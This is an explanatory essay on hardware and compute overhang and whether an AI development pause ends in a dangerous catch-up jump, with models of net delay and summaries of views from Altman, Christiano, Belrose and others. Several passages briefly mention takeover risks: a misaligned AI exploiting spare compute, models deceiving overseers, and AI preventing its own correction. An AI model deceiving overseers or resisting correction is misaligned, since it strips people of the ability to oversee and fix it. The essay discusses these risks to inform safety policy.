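# Hardware overhang and whether time bought by an AI slowdown gets used well

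## What hardware overhang means and how a pause could cause it

Hardware overhang is computing power that AI developers could use to improve their models quickly but do not use. Some writers call it "compute overhang". The term comes up mostly in arguments about slowing AI down. If governments or the companies themselves stopped larger training runs for two years, chip factories would keep producing, and researchers might keep finding better methods. When the pause ended, developers would own far more computing power than their newest models took to train, and they could use all of it to train the next one. Critics of a slowdown therefore argue that it would gain little time and end with an abrupt jump in what AI can do.

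A separate objection is that people would waste any time they gained. Both objections concern frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest level of ability reached so far. A slowdown is worthwhile only if it delays dangerous abilities and people do something useful before those abilities arrive.

### Where a model's abilities come from

Companies train large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two stages. Kaplan (2026), writing from inside Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes them briefly in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and developers track its progress with the pretraining loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Reinforcement learning then teaches the model to do things such as write code, solve science problems and behave as a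 helpful assistant.

Both stages use training compute, the arithmetic operations that go into making a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The amount a developer can afford is its spending multiplied by the price-performance of chips, which is the number of FLOP a dollar buys. If a developer triples its budget while chips come to do twice as much work per dollar, it gets six times the compute. According to figures cited in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, which is roughly a fourfold increase each year.

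The remaining ingredient is algorithmic progress, meaning better methods and data that let a model reach the same ability with less compute. A method that halves the compute needed for some ability has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Researchers therefore often talk about effective compute, which is training compute (C) multiplied by an efficiency factor for the algorithms (A).

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecasting model on this product. They measure an AI agent's ability by its time horizon, the human working time required for software tasks that the agent completes half the time. They assume that the time horizon depends only on A × C, and they looked for evidence in two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share nearly the same methods. Within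 each family, each doubling of compute went with a roughly constant percentage increase in the time horizon. A single slope fitted both families well, accounting for about 91% of the variation, or 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each run had balanced model size against data. They do not call this decisive. Two families is a small sample, and the curve flattens a little at the top.

Their model's second equation describes how algorithms improve. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips, so algorithms improve faster when experimental compute grows faster. Together, the two equations imply that ability grows in proportion to compute. If the growth rate of all research and training compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon also halves.

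This result assumes that compute limits algorithmic research and that labour, human or artificial, does not. When an appendix adds researchers' labour as a second input, algorithmic progress keeps part of its speed if only compute growth slows. The assumption looked safer in 2025 than it does now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated from OpenAI's data that its pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. So a rule that fits the years up to 2025 may understate how much progress can continue without more chips.

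AI developers use their chips to train models, to run finished models for paying customers (called inference), and to run experiments, some of them on safety. The word "overhang" has meant one thing for training and another for inference.

### Two meanings of overhang

The older meaning concerns running AI. *Hardware overhang* (AI Impacts, 2018) describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. The first powerful AI is then probably followed at once by a great many more, since the owners of that hardware can switch it over. If the software comes first, while the hardware to run it is still expensive, the first powerful AI is costly and stays rare for a while. The wiki entry *Computing Overhang*, on the discussion forum LessWrong, emphasizes algorithms. It describes a new algorithm that uses existing computers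 far more efficiently than its predecessors, so that a powerful AI needs only a small fraction of the available hardware and can copy itself across the rest.

A hardware overhang can happen without a pause. The idea concerns the order in which hardware and software arrive, and it was part of a debate about "takeoff", the speed at which AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "hardware overhang" in that debate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

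Some people have concluded from hardware overhang that AI development should move quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the reasoning. If the smartest AIs always need nearly all of the world's computers to run, no single breakthrough can release thousands of them at once, and society has time to adapt. On this view, developers should advance quickly to keep the hardware in use. The page rejects this argument. One of its replies is that if building an AI takes far more compute than running it, the end of a training run frees enough hardware for large numbers of copies. There would then be an overhang in the older sense, however fast the developer had raced.

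Arguments about a pause use the newer meaning, which concerns training. The forum post *Taboo “compute overhang”* gives the most useful definition, which is that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. If the largest run so far used 10^26 FLOP, and its developer could do one of 10^27 next month, the overhang is tenfold. An overhang can exist without a slowdown if companies have chosen to spend less on training than they could afford. A slowdown creates one by forbidding companies to spend that much.

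The post's author asked friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got several answers. The most common was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists somewhere in the world. The author considers that definition useless, with good reason. Very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so we can't judge an overhang by hardware alone. The important quantity is how much compute a developer could actually use with the methods it has.

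A slowdown can also create an algorithmic overhang alongside the hardware one, if researchers find better training methods that nobody has yet applied to a frontier model. Either overhang produces a jump in capabilities only when the restriction ends or somebody gets around it.

### Two simple models of what follows a pause

In one simple case, there is no jump after a pause. Progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year pause delays every later ability by two years. This would happen if progress depended mostly on things that stop during a pause, such as what developers learn from building each model about how to build the next.

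The other answer is catch-up, in which chips and methods drive an underlying trend that continues while training is paused. After the pause, progress is faster than normal until models reach the level they would have reached without it. The net delay is how much later a given ability arrives after accounting for catch-up, and it can be much shorter than the pause.

Suppose a pause lasts T = 2 years, and progress afterwards runs at k = 3 times the normal rate. When the pause ends, developers are two years of normal progress behind where they would have been without the pause. They then make three years of normal progress each year, while the old trend advances by one, so the gap shrinks by k − 1 = 2 years of progress per year. They catch up with the old trend after T/(k − 1) = 1 year, which is three years after the pause began.

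| Distance of the ability when the pause begins | Arrival with no pause | Arrival if progress resumes at the old rate | Arrival if progress catches up | Net delay with catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 years | 0.75 years | 2.75 years | 2.25 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.5 years | 1.5 years | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| 3 years | 3 years | 5 years | 3 years | none |
| 4 years | 4 years | 6 years | 4 years | none |

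With catch-up, an ability that is 1.5 years away when a two-year pause begins arrives after 2.5 years, a net delay of one year. Frontier models do not improve for the first two years, and then developers make 1.5 years of progress in six months. During those six months, anyone who needs to study each new level of ability before the next appears has a third of the usual time to do it. An ability that is three years away is not delayed. If the pause lasts T years and progress afterward is k times as fast as usual, an ability d years away that appears during the catch-up arrives at T + d/k, for a net delay of T − d(1 − 1/k). The pause therefore delays the nearest abilities most and has no effect on when distant ones arrive.

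The constant k is assumed for convenience, and Gan's paper, an economic model of a single AI laboratory, shows how catch-up could happen without it. The model covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, which in the paper's scenario takes 18 months at full speed. The laboratory's compute doubles every six months, and four times the research compute makes research twice as fast. If the laboratory halts capabilities research (work that makes models more able) for the first 12 months while new chips keep arriving, it restarts with four times the compute it had when it stopped. It then does research twice as fast as before and completes every later stage more quickly than it would have without the pause.

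With those numbers, Gan's formula implies that the first small step after the pause comes 12 months late. A milestone due at month 6 comes about 9 months late, one due at month 12 about 7, and the last, due at month 18, about 5. The delay keeps shrinking but never disappears, because the laboratory still has to do the research it skipped. In this scenario nobody works on better methods during the halt, so only hardware builds up. Compute also grows at the same rate whatever the regulator does, which Gan lists among the model's limits. If investors bought fewer chips because of the pause, the laboratory would restart with less compute and the later milestones would slip further.

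### How stored growth compounds

When methods improve as well, the two kinds of overhang multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute available for a training run grows 3-fold a year and algorithms become 6 times as efficient each year. Effective compute then grows 3 × 6 = 18-fold a year. A two-year pause that slowed neither would create a 324-fold overhang in effective compute, from a 9-fold gain in hardware multiplied by a 36-fold gain in algorithms.

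Suppose both grow at half that rate during the pause. Because growth compounds, this means half in logarithmic terms, so each year's growth factor falls to its square root, or about 1.7 for compute and 2.4 for algorithms. Over two years, the stored gain is then 18-fold, whereas simply halving the full-speed total of 324 would give 162. The estimate is also sensitive to the starting rates. If algorithmic progress is 3.5-fold a year, as Whitfill and colleagues estimate, the full-speed total drops from 324 to about 110.

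These factors are easier to understand as years of normal growth. At 18-fold a year, a store of 324 is two years of growth and a store of 18 is one. The factors don't directly measure how capable the next model would be.

The two simple models differ in how much of the growth in chips and methods continues during a pause. If all of it continues through a two-year pause, developers can eventually recover both lost years, as in the catch-up model. If none continues, they recover nothing, as in the resume model. If half continues, they recover one year and stay one year behind for good. Most of the dispute about overhang is over what fraction continues and how fast developers could put the accumulated chips and methods to use.

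In the example with k = 3, developers would have to use up the whole two-year store within a year while keeping up normal growth. Effective compute would rise 324 × 18 = 5,832-fold in twelve months, against 18-fold in an ordinary year. Whitfill and colleagues treat such transitions as instantaneous in their equations, but acknowledge that in reality some time must pass between getting compute and having a finished model, if only because training takes a while.

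### Kinds of slowdown

Some "slowdown" proposals would stop an activity outright, while others amount to pacing, which means holding progress below its maximum speed without stopping it.

- A pause halts capabilities research for a fixed time, and the freed compute goes either to customers or to safety research.
- A ceiling on training compute bans runs above a set number of FLOP; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sketches the machinery for enforcing one worldwide, under the name "Compute Pause Button".
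- A long-term moratorium, which *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls the Halt, ends only when humanity has good reason to believe that advanced AI will not cause a catastrophe.
- A cap on compute for capabilities research leaves the rest free for other work, and needs a workable definition of that research, which Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to supply.
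- A waiting period keeps a developer from using its newest models to help build more capable ones; the forecasting group AI Futures Project gives nine months as an example.
- A risk ceiling makes a developer slow down whenever outside assessors put the monthly chance of catastrophe above a limit, 1% per company in the same group's example.
- A limit on pretraining loss, an idea of OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki that Kaplan discusses, commits a developer not to pass a given loss until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

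### Calls for a slowdown since 2023

The public debate dates from 22 March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Other AI development would continue, and laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety protocols. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures. According to the *If Anyone Builds It* page, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cited overhang that year as a reason to go faster. The page adds that his later rush to build far more computing hardware showed the argument to be hollow.

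In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the companies. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to ask explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, so that buying time would be an option. Their request was narrower than the one in 2023 and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

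Amodei's essay followed in September, with a three-step plan: outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that proves possible. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei writes that a pause "made little sense" at the time of the 2023 letter because models were too weak to show the problems researchers would need to study, so nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Amodei thinks today's models do show those problems, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if people spent it on alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend).

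In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

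## The case that a pause ends in a more dangerous jump

Sam Altman made an overhang argument in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published a month before the 2023 open letter. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman considered whether AGI would come soon or late and whether takeoff would then be slow or fast, and wrote that many people at OpenAI thought soon and slow was the safest combination. He wrote that building AGI early would make coordination easier and would probably bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang" (reproduced in the LessWrong forum discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). A slower takeoff would give researchers time to solve the safety problem by experiment, and everyone else time to adapt.

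The argument rests on scarcity: while compute is expensive, developers can improve an AGI only as fast as they can get more chips.

Some forum readers found the phrase confusing. One objected that companies in 2023 could still spend far more on training than they did, so an AGI built very soon would come with a large overhang. Another answered that Altman probably had a delay in mind. After ten years without work on AGI, hardware might have improved so much that a dangerous system could run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Their exchange showed that "AGI in ten years" could mean either that developers work for ten years and then succeed, or that they stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. Altman's argument is much stronger against stopping and restarting than against slow progress.

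In *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, Hadshar and Lintz applied the argument to regulation, writing that a moratorium on large training runs "directly translates to a larger compute overhang". They also acknowledged that reaching AGI earlier leaves less time overall, so the safety gained from a gradual takeoff has to outweigh the safety lost by having less time.

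Altman's position has changed a good deal. According to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*, he said in early 2025 that a fast takeoff seemed "more plausible than I thought a couple of years ago". Like the *If Anyone Builds It* page, *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* criticises his plans to expand chip production for contradicting the 2023 argument. Its author later counted up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals that OpenAI secured in 2025. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

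By July 2026 Sam Altman supported pacing (CBS News, *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*), and in September he accepted that it would have a cost (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*). Later that month he told the UN Security Council that companies should not train models without a strong case that people will keep control of them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 30 November he called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). His support for pacing is only partly a reversal, because the 2023 essay already predicted that developers would slow down together at critical junctures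 and suggested that they might one day agree to limit the growth of training compute.

### Christiano's trade between early and late time

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, focused on easy improvements that nobody had yet made. He had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Critics said RLHF hastened the danger by making AI more profitable. In early 2023 Christiano replied that if safety researchers had avoided it, people would have underestimated AI for longer, "slowing progress now but leading to faster and more abrupt change later". Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes this passage to argue against it.

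Christiano reasons that an easy improvement stays easy, so once the incentive is large enough, companies quickly make it, along with every other one they have neglected. By the same reasoning, he would much rather the training runs for the first AI able to transform the world cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because a developer that starts from lower spending can scale up faster.

In the discussion that followed, he roughly estimated that making AI look better a year sooner might bring dangerous AI forward by only half a year, because growing investment, improving chips, training new researchers and building products also take time. He guessed that most of the safety community's work was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to a catastrophe. Losing a year now and gaining half a year later breaks even if the later time is twice as valuable.

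The same calculation applies to a slowdown. Let f be the fraction of the time gained that is later lost to catch-up, and let v be the value of a year near dangerous capability relative to a year now. Each year gained now then means losing f years later, which are worth f × v years now, so slowing down helps only if f × v is less than 1.

In the earlier example of a two-year pause with catch-up at three times the normal rate, an ability that was 1.5 years away arrives one year late. Catch-up removes half the gained time, so f is one half, and the pause is worthwhile if one late year is worth less than two early ones. For an ability that was three years away, f is 1 and the net delay is zero, but the pause still does harm if late time is worth more than early time.

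Conjecture, an AI safety company, objected that using up an overhang is the same as discovering abilities sooner. Its example was prompting a model to reason step by step. A small circle of users knew this technique for years before the large laboratories trained models to do it, and in Conjecture's view the delay usefully slowed progress. Christiano would expect the lost progress to come back quickly once companies noticed. Even so, he thought that speeding up had probably become harmful on balance around the time of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, but that overhang made it less harmful than people supposed.

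Conjecture also quotes a related argument from the safety researcher Rohin Shah, who was sceptical of slowing AI because cheaper compute and more efficient algorithms would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. In Shah's version, a longer delay would leave more computing power available to a misaligned AI when it appeared, even without a rush of new training runs.

Christiano now argues, in the November 2026 podcast *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), that the laboratories should pause algorithmic progress until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Otherwise, he fears, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the laboratories could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*,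 quotes him on the laboratories' algorithm work: "I think they should stop that right now". Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking as a private citizen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises the condition for resuming more broadly, saying that security and alignment must be ready for further progress.

The change is consistent with his 2023 reasoning. He now thinks there is a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If that is right, the late period when extra time is valuable has already begun, and there is little reason to save time for later. Stopping algorithmic research would also keep an algorithmic overhang from building up, which a ban on large training runs alone would not do.

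### Belrose on hardware that keeps improving

The AI researcher Nora Belrose gave the fullest version of the case in September 2023, in an essay for an online debate about pausing AI. She expected a pause to end in a jump. She also expected it to weaken safety research, which in her view had stagnated before there were large models to study, and to push AI development towards less careful countries.

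Most proposals at the time, including the open letter, would have restricted the training of AI models but not research on chips. Belrose thought any politically realistic pause would do the same, because consumer electronics and a wide range of scientific and commercial work depend on the graphics processors (GPUs) that also train AI. She also expected existing models to improve during the pause, since cheaper computing would let them try out many ideas, compare them and check their own work.

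Between 2006 and 2021, the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it rises 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. If governments lift the pause all at once, developers can put the whole gain into training immediately. Belrose expected this to lead to a rapid and fairly discontinuous rise in AI ability, and possibly a fast takeoff.

Her figures are for very long pauses. The same rate gives about 15% more computing per dollar after six months, the length proposed in the open letter, and about 74% more after two years. These gains look small, but they leave out better algorithms and growth in spending. If effective compute grows 18-fold a year, as in the earlier illustration, a 16-fold gain takes less than a year. A short pause could therefore produce a large overhang, but only if companies kept buying chips they could not fully use and researchers kept finding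 better methods.

A jump can also come before anyone lifts the pause. One commenter on *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* said that if training runs were capped at 10^26 FLOP for a decade or more, a rogue group could then easily train a far more powerful AI than anyone else had. Belrose similarly expected enforcement to get harder every year as training hardware became cheaper and smaller.

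### Why not lift the pause gradually?

Belrose agreed that an ideal pause would end gradually, with limits on computing power relaxed over a fairly long period, but thought this could not fully solve the problem. While the limits were being relaxed, the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause.

At her growth rate, the compute a given budget buys normally doubles every 30 months, so a ten-year pause builds up a 16-fold gain. If a regulator then relaxes the limit over five years, new chips add a further 4-fold gain, and developers have to absorb a 64-fold gain in those five years. The compute they can buy with a given budget then doubles every 10 months. If the release takes twenty years, it doubles every 20 months. In general, a pause of T years that a regulator unwinds over L years makes this growth 1 + T/L times as fast as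 normal, so a longer release always slows the growth but never quite returns it to normal.

This argument assumes that developers will eventually be free to use all the available hardware. A regulator could instead let the limit rise at the normal rate permanently. Growth would then never exceed its earlier rate, but the regulator would have to keep enforcing a limit below what the hardware allowed.

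Belrose also doubted that governments would follow a careful schedule. She expected the end of the pause to become a culture-war fight with little connection to the state of safety research. As countries outside the agreement caught up, pressure would grow inside it to lift every restriction quickly. She considered a truly global pause very unlikely, and opposed one even if it were possible, because she feared that the powers needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny. Her prediction of a sudden end is therefore a judgement about politics, and calculations about hardware can't confirm or refute it.

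### Why speed matters more near dangerous ability

Belrose bases her case against sudden progress on what she calls the feedback loop of alignment, in which researchers observe how a model behaves, choose a correction, apply it and see whether it worked. If each model is only modestly stronger than the last, they can also use the previous, well-tested model to help align the new one. After a large jump, the older model may be too weak to judge the new one.

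Suppose researchers need four months to find a flaw in a new model, fix it and check the fix. If a new model comes out every six months, they finish before the next one appears. If models come out three times as fast, one every two months, two newer models are out by the time the same work is finished, so the results describe an old model.

With weak models, this might not matter much. People can usually survive the mistakes and correct them later, and the models may not yet show the failures that researchers most need to study. Christiano expected most effective safety work to come from people working with systems much closer to posing a risk, such as ones that could deceive their overseers. A rush at that stage shortens the period when researchers can learn the most. A mistake may also be permanent if the AI can stop anyone from correcting it. Belrose attributed almost all the risk of catastrophe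 from misaligned AI to fast takeoffs. She pointed out that pessimists such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who disagree with her about much else, also think the main danger is having to get things right on the first critical try.

Gradual progress also has benefits for society. In a 2023 essay, Altman expected a gradual transition to let people and institutions experience AI's benefits and harms, adapt the economy and pass regulation while the stakes were still low. Discussion of his chip plans raised another benefit. If weaker AI agents are already guarding people's money and computers, the first AGI will find fewer weaknesses to exploit. Companies and governments need time to set up these defences, and a sudden jump could bring AGI before they have done so.

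Belrose expected gradual progress by default partly because the returns to training compute diminish fairly sharply, but this somewhat weakens her case because it also limits the jump after a pause. Sixteen times the compute should produce much less than a 16-fold improvement in performance. Her argument still holds if even a moderate improvement is dangerous when it comes too quickly to test.

### The premises

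The full case, that a pause ends in a jump and leaves people less safe than if they had never paused, has four premises.

- Inputs keep growing during the pause. In the discussion of Altman's chip plans, a commenter imagined everyone on Earth hibernating for 20 years and then resuming where they left off. Takeoff would be exactly as fast as before, because no chips or ideas would have accumulated.
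- The pause ends suddenly, because governments abandon it or somebody evades it. A slow release spreads the same growth over more time.
- Catch-up is nearly full. If developers recover only a small part of the lost progress, most of the delay remains and the final approach is not much shorter.
- Compressed time costs more than the delay gains. With full catch-up, this is true whenever a year near dangerous ability is worth more than a year now. If catch-up takes back only half the gained time, the later year has to be worth more than twice as much.

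## The case that overhang is a weak objection to slowing down

Developers who fully catch up after a pause only return to the old trend, so catch-up can't by itself make dangerous AI arrive earlier than it would have without the pause. In the earlier example of a two-year pause with catch-up at three times the normal rate, no ability arrived ahead of the old trend. The overhang objection must therefore be about the speed of the last steps, which come closer together during catch-up.

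### Could a pause bring dangerous AI sooner?

The old trend is an upper limit only if a pause doesn't strengthen whatever drives progress, and new rivals might strengthen it. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, argued that while large training runs are banned, new companies can learn what OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already know, and that they have more reason to invest because they can race the leaders when the ban ends.

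Suppose developers rejoin the old trend three years after the pause began, and the extra competition then keeps progress 20% faster than before. An ability that was eight years away when the pause began arrives ten months early, but abilities that were less than three years away don't come any sooner.

A leader that pauses alone raises a different problem. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the frontier stands still for about six months and then moves at the rival's pace. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that AI companies need a lead over their competitors to be able to take precautions such as closer monitoring during training. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says its views are independent.) This is a good reason to worry about who builds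 dangerous AI and how carefully, but it doesn't show that anyone would build it earlier.

The fear that a developer will lose its lead by stopping is also hard to reconcile with the fear that AI capabilities will jump when it restarts. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), the AI policy researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out that both depend on how far a developer can catch up after stopping. If it can catch up fully, a leader that stops alone can later regain its place. If it can't, it loses its lead for good, but there is no jump. Critics therefore can't make both objections at full strength, except where a rival might build dangerous AI before the leader restarts.

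A leading company could also make its pause conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a company stop capabilities research, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume training if others don't follow. Irving admits that this plan isn't strictly easier to sell than an unconditional pause. The company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were responding, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

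Research could also leave models more capable after a cap on compute than they would have been without one. A commenter on Stein-Perlman's essay suggested that developers with ever more chips neglect methods that are hard to find but far more efficient. A cap might make them look for these methods, some of which might also work at larger scale. Stein-Perlman was sceptical, because this requires that such methods exist and that the laboratories aren't already looking for them. The doubt is reasonable, but Stein-Perlman held it tentatively and had no measurements to support it.

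### Stein-Perlman's two conditions

Stein-Perlman argues that a limit on training compute causes a rush later only if the limit ends suddenly or somebody evades it, and only if progress can then catch up most of the way to where it would have been. A stable limit that nobody can evade wouldn't cause a rush, whatever developers would do without it. Some ways of slowing AI, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, don't create this kind of overhang.

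How easily people can evade a limit depends partly on where governments set it. Training runs above 10^26 FLOP are much easier to monitor than runs above 10^20. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) adds that algorithmic research is harder to monitor than chips. As methods improve, any compute outside the restriction can produce more capable AI, which could limit how long an international agreement lasts.

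Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, still considers the case for being able to slow down "quite strong". The essay lists overhang among the ways restraint could backfire, but Carlsmith worries more that restraint would concentrate power or give ground to authoritarian governments.

The second condition, catch-up, is doubtful because developers learn from each training run. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the developer had done one of 10^27 a year earlier, though Stein-Perlman doesn't know how much better. Some improvements in method also become possible, or worthwhile, only at larger scale. And AI progress, on balance, speeds up further AI progress, so developers who pause also lose the progress that the models they would have built would have helped to produce. This last point is stronger now than in 2023, because AI systems do much more of the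 work of building their successors.

Learning between runs would slow a jump in training compute but not prevent it. Suppose a pause leaves a developer with enough hardware to go from 10^26 to 10^28 FLOP. If it cautiously does a 10^27 run first and spends six months on each of the two runs, it finishes in a year. If training compute normally grows 3-fold a year, the same hundredfold increase would usually take about four years. Stein-Perlman concludes only that the amount of catch-up would be somewhere between none and full.

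### A harmful pause or a less helpful one

*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes two meanings of "overhang makes a pause worse." One is that a pause makes the world less safe than it would be without one. The other is that a pause helps less than its length suggests. Any catch-up is enough to prove the second claim, but proving the first takes much more.

According to the post, arguing that overhang makes a pause harmful requires showing two things. The first is that most progress on alignment will come from studying models close to superhuman ability. The second is that capabilities would rebound extremely fast after the pause, so that when models reach a given level, researchers understand alignment less well than they would have without the pause. The post accepts the first for the sake of argument and disputes the second. Its author also starts out suspicious of any claim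 that a policy's indirect effect outweighs its direct one, since such claims are sometimes true but need good evidence.

The post's main example compares two paths from 0 to 10 points of ability. On one, models gain a point every year, and on the other, they gain nothing for nine years and then all ten points in the tenth. The steady path looks safer because researchers can study models at each level. But this assumes AI becomes dangerous at ten points. If the danger starts at two, it arrives after two years on the steady path and after more than nine on the other. The comparison also assumes that developers would gain all ten points in the last year, and that lessons from harmless models still apply to dangerous ones.

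So the speed of the rebound matters a great deal. Suppose a dangerous ability is 18 months away, and researchers learn most during the last six months of normal progress before it. Without a pause, they get 12 ordinary months and 6 valuable ones. With a two-year pause and threefold catch-up, they get 28 ordinary months and 2 valuable ones. They lose four valuable months and gain 16 ordinary ones, so the pause does harm only if a valuable month is worth more than four ordinary months. (The earlier break-even figure of two counted all 18 months as valuable.)

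If developers need as long to use up the overhang as the final approach would have taken without a pause, researchers lose none of the valuable time. Many people who worry about overhang expect that final approach to last only a couple of years. For them to be right that a pause does harm, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or a year at most. The post's author thinks this is unlikely because chips, algorithms, engineering tools and teams all have to improve, and many of those improvements have to happen in sequence.

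A pause also helps most if dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived during the pause. In 2023, that was very unlikely for a pause of a year or two. It is much more likely now if Christiano's one-in-three estimate for the coming year is even roughly right.

One commenter raised a good objection, calculating that a three-year pause would create a 32,000-fold overhang: 64-fold from three generations of Nvidia chips, another 64-fold from better algorithms, and 8-fold from budgets that double every year. The hardware figure is much too high. At the rate Belrose used, a dollar buys only about 2.3 times as much computing after three years, which cuts the total to about 1,200-fold. That is still an enormous increase if a developer can use it all at once. But the same assumptions give the same increase over three years without a pause, so the danger again depends on how quickly developers could absorb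 it.

The author replied that Nvidia and its customers would plan for lower demand during a pause, so fewer chips would accumulate. The reader answered that people also buy Nvidia's chips for video games and to run existing models.

A more damaging objection is that governments would probably ban only the largest training runs. Companies would still sell their existing models, buy chips and look for better methods. One commenter estimated that this would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place. The figure is a guess, but the post's argument is much weaker for a narrow ban, because it relies on a pause broad enough to reduce demand for nearly everything that AI development uses.

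Another comment suggested that such a ban might push research towards designs whose reasoning is harder to follow than that of language models. It also suggested that researchers might instead put more effort into building agents out of existing language models, which the commenter thought offered the best chance of alignment.

### Why temporary bans rarely end all at once

In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger looked for overhang in other technologies and found no good example (*Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, AI Impacts). One explanation he suggests is that an overhang turns into a jump when a government bans something for a fixed time and then lifts the ban completely, which governments don't usually do.

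Legislatures and regulators exist largely to respond to problems with new rules, and they have less reason to spend time repealing old ones. When a temporary ban is about to expire, the coalition that won it still exists and is now defending the status quo. The industry that opposes the ban has probably lost money and influence in the meantime. Heninger therefore expects most temporary bans to last, unless their consequences are so visibly bad that they provoke a stronger reaction than the movement that created them.

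When governments do end a ban, they often keep part of it. In 1974 scientists agreed to suspend experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The Asilomar conference of 1975 replaced the moratorium with strict guidelines. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but Heninger notes that the rules are still stricter than before the moratorium. Similarly, a ban on large AI training runs might give way to a licensing system that lets developers use their stored compute only in stages.

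AI might not follow this pattern. Heninger's mechanism works partly by weakening the industry, but AI companies could keep earning money from existing models during a ban on larger ones. They would also have a strong argument for repeal if a rival country was catching up, which is the pressure Belrose had in mind. International restraint can also end abruptly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union suddenly resumed in 1961.

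The political argument also doesn't apply to a company that pauses voluntarily, because its managers can restart whenever they choose without waiting for a law to be repealed. A sudden restart is therefore more likely after a voluntary pause than after a legal one, though a voluntary pause will probably be short and leave less to catch up on.

### The opposite fear: a pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, took part in the same 2023 debate as Belrose but worried that a slowdown could become permanent. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten years beyond when it would otherwise arrive, with no fixed end date. Governments could ban it outright, keep extending a temporary ban, or regulate it so heavily that nobody could build it.

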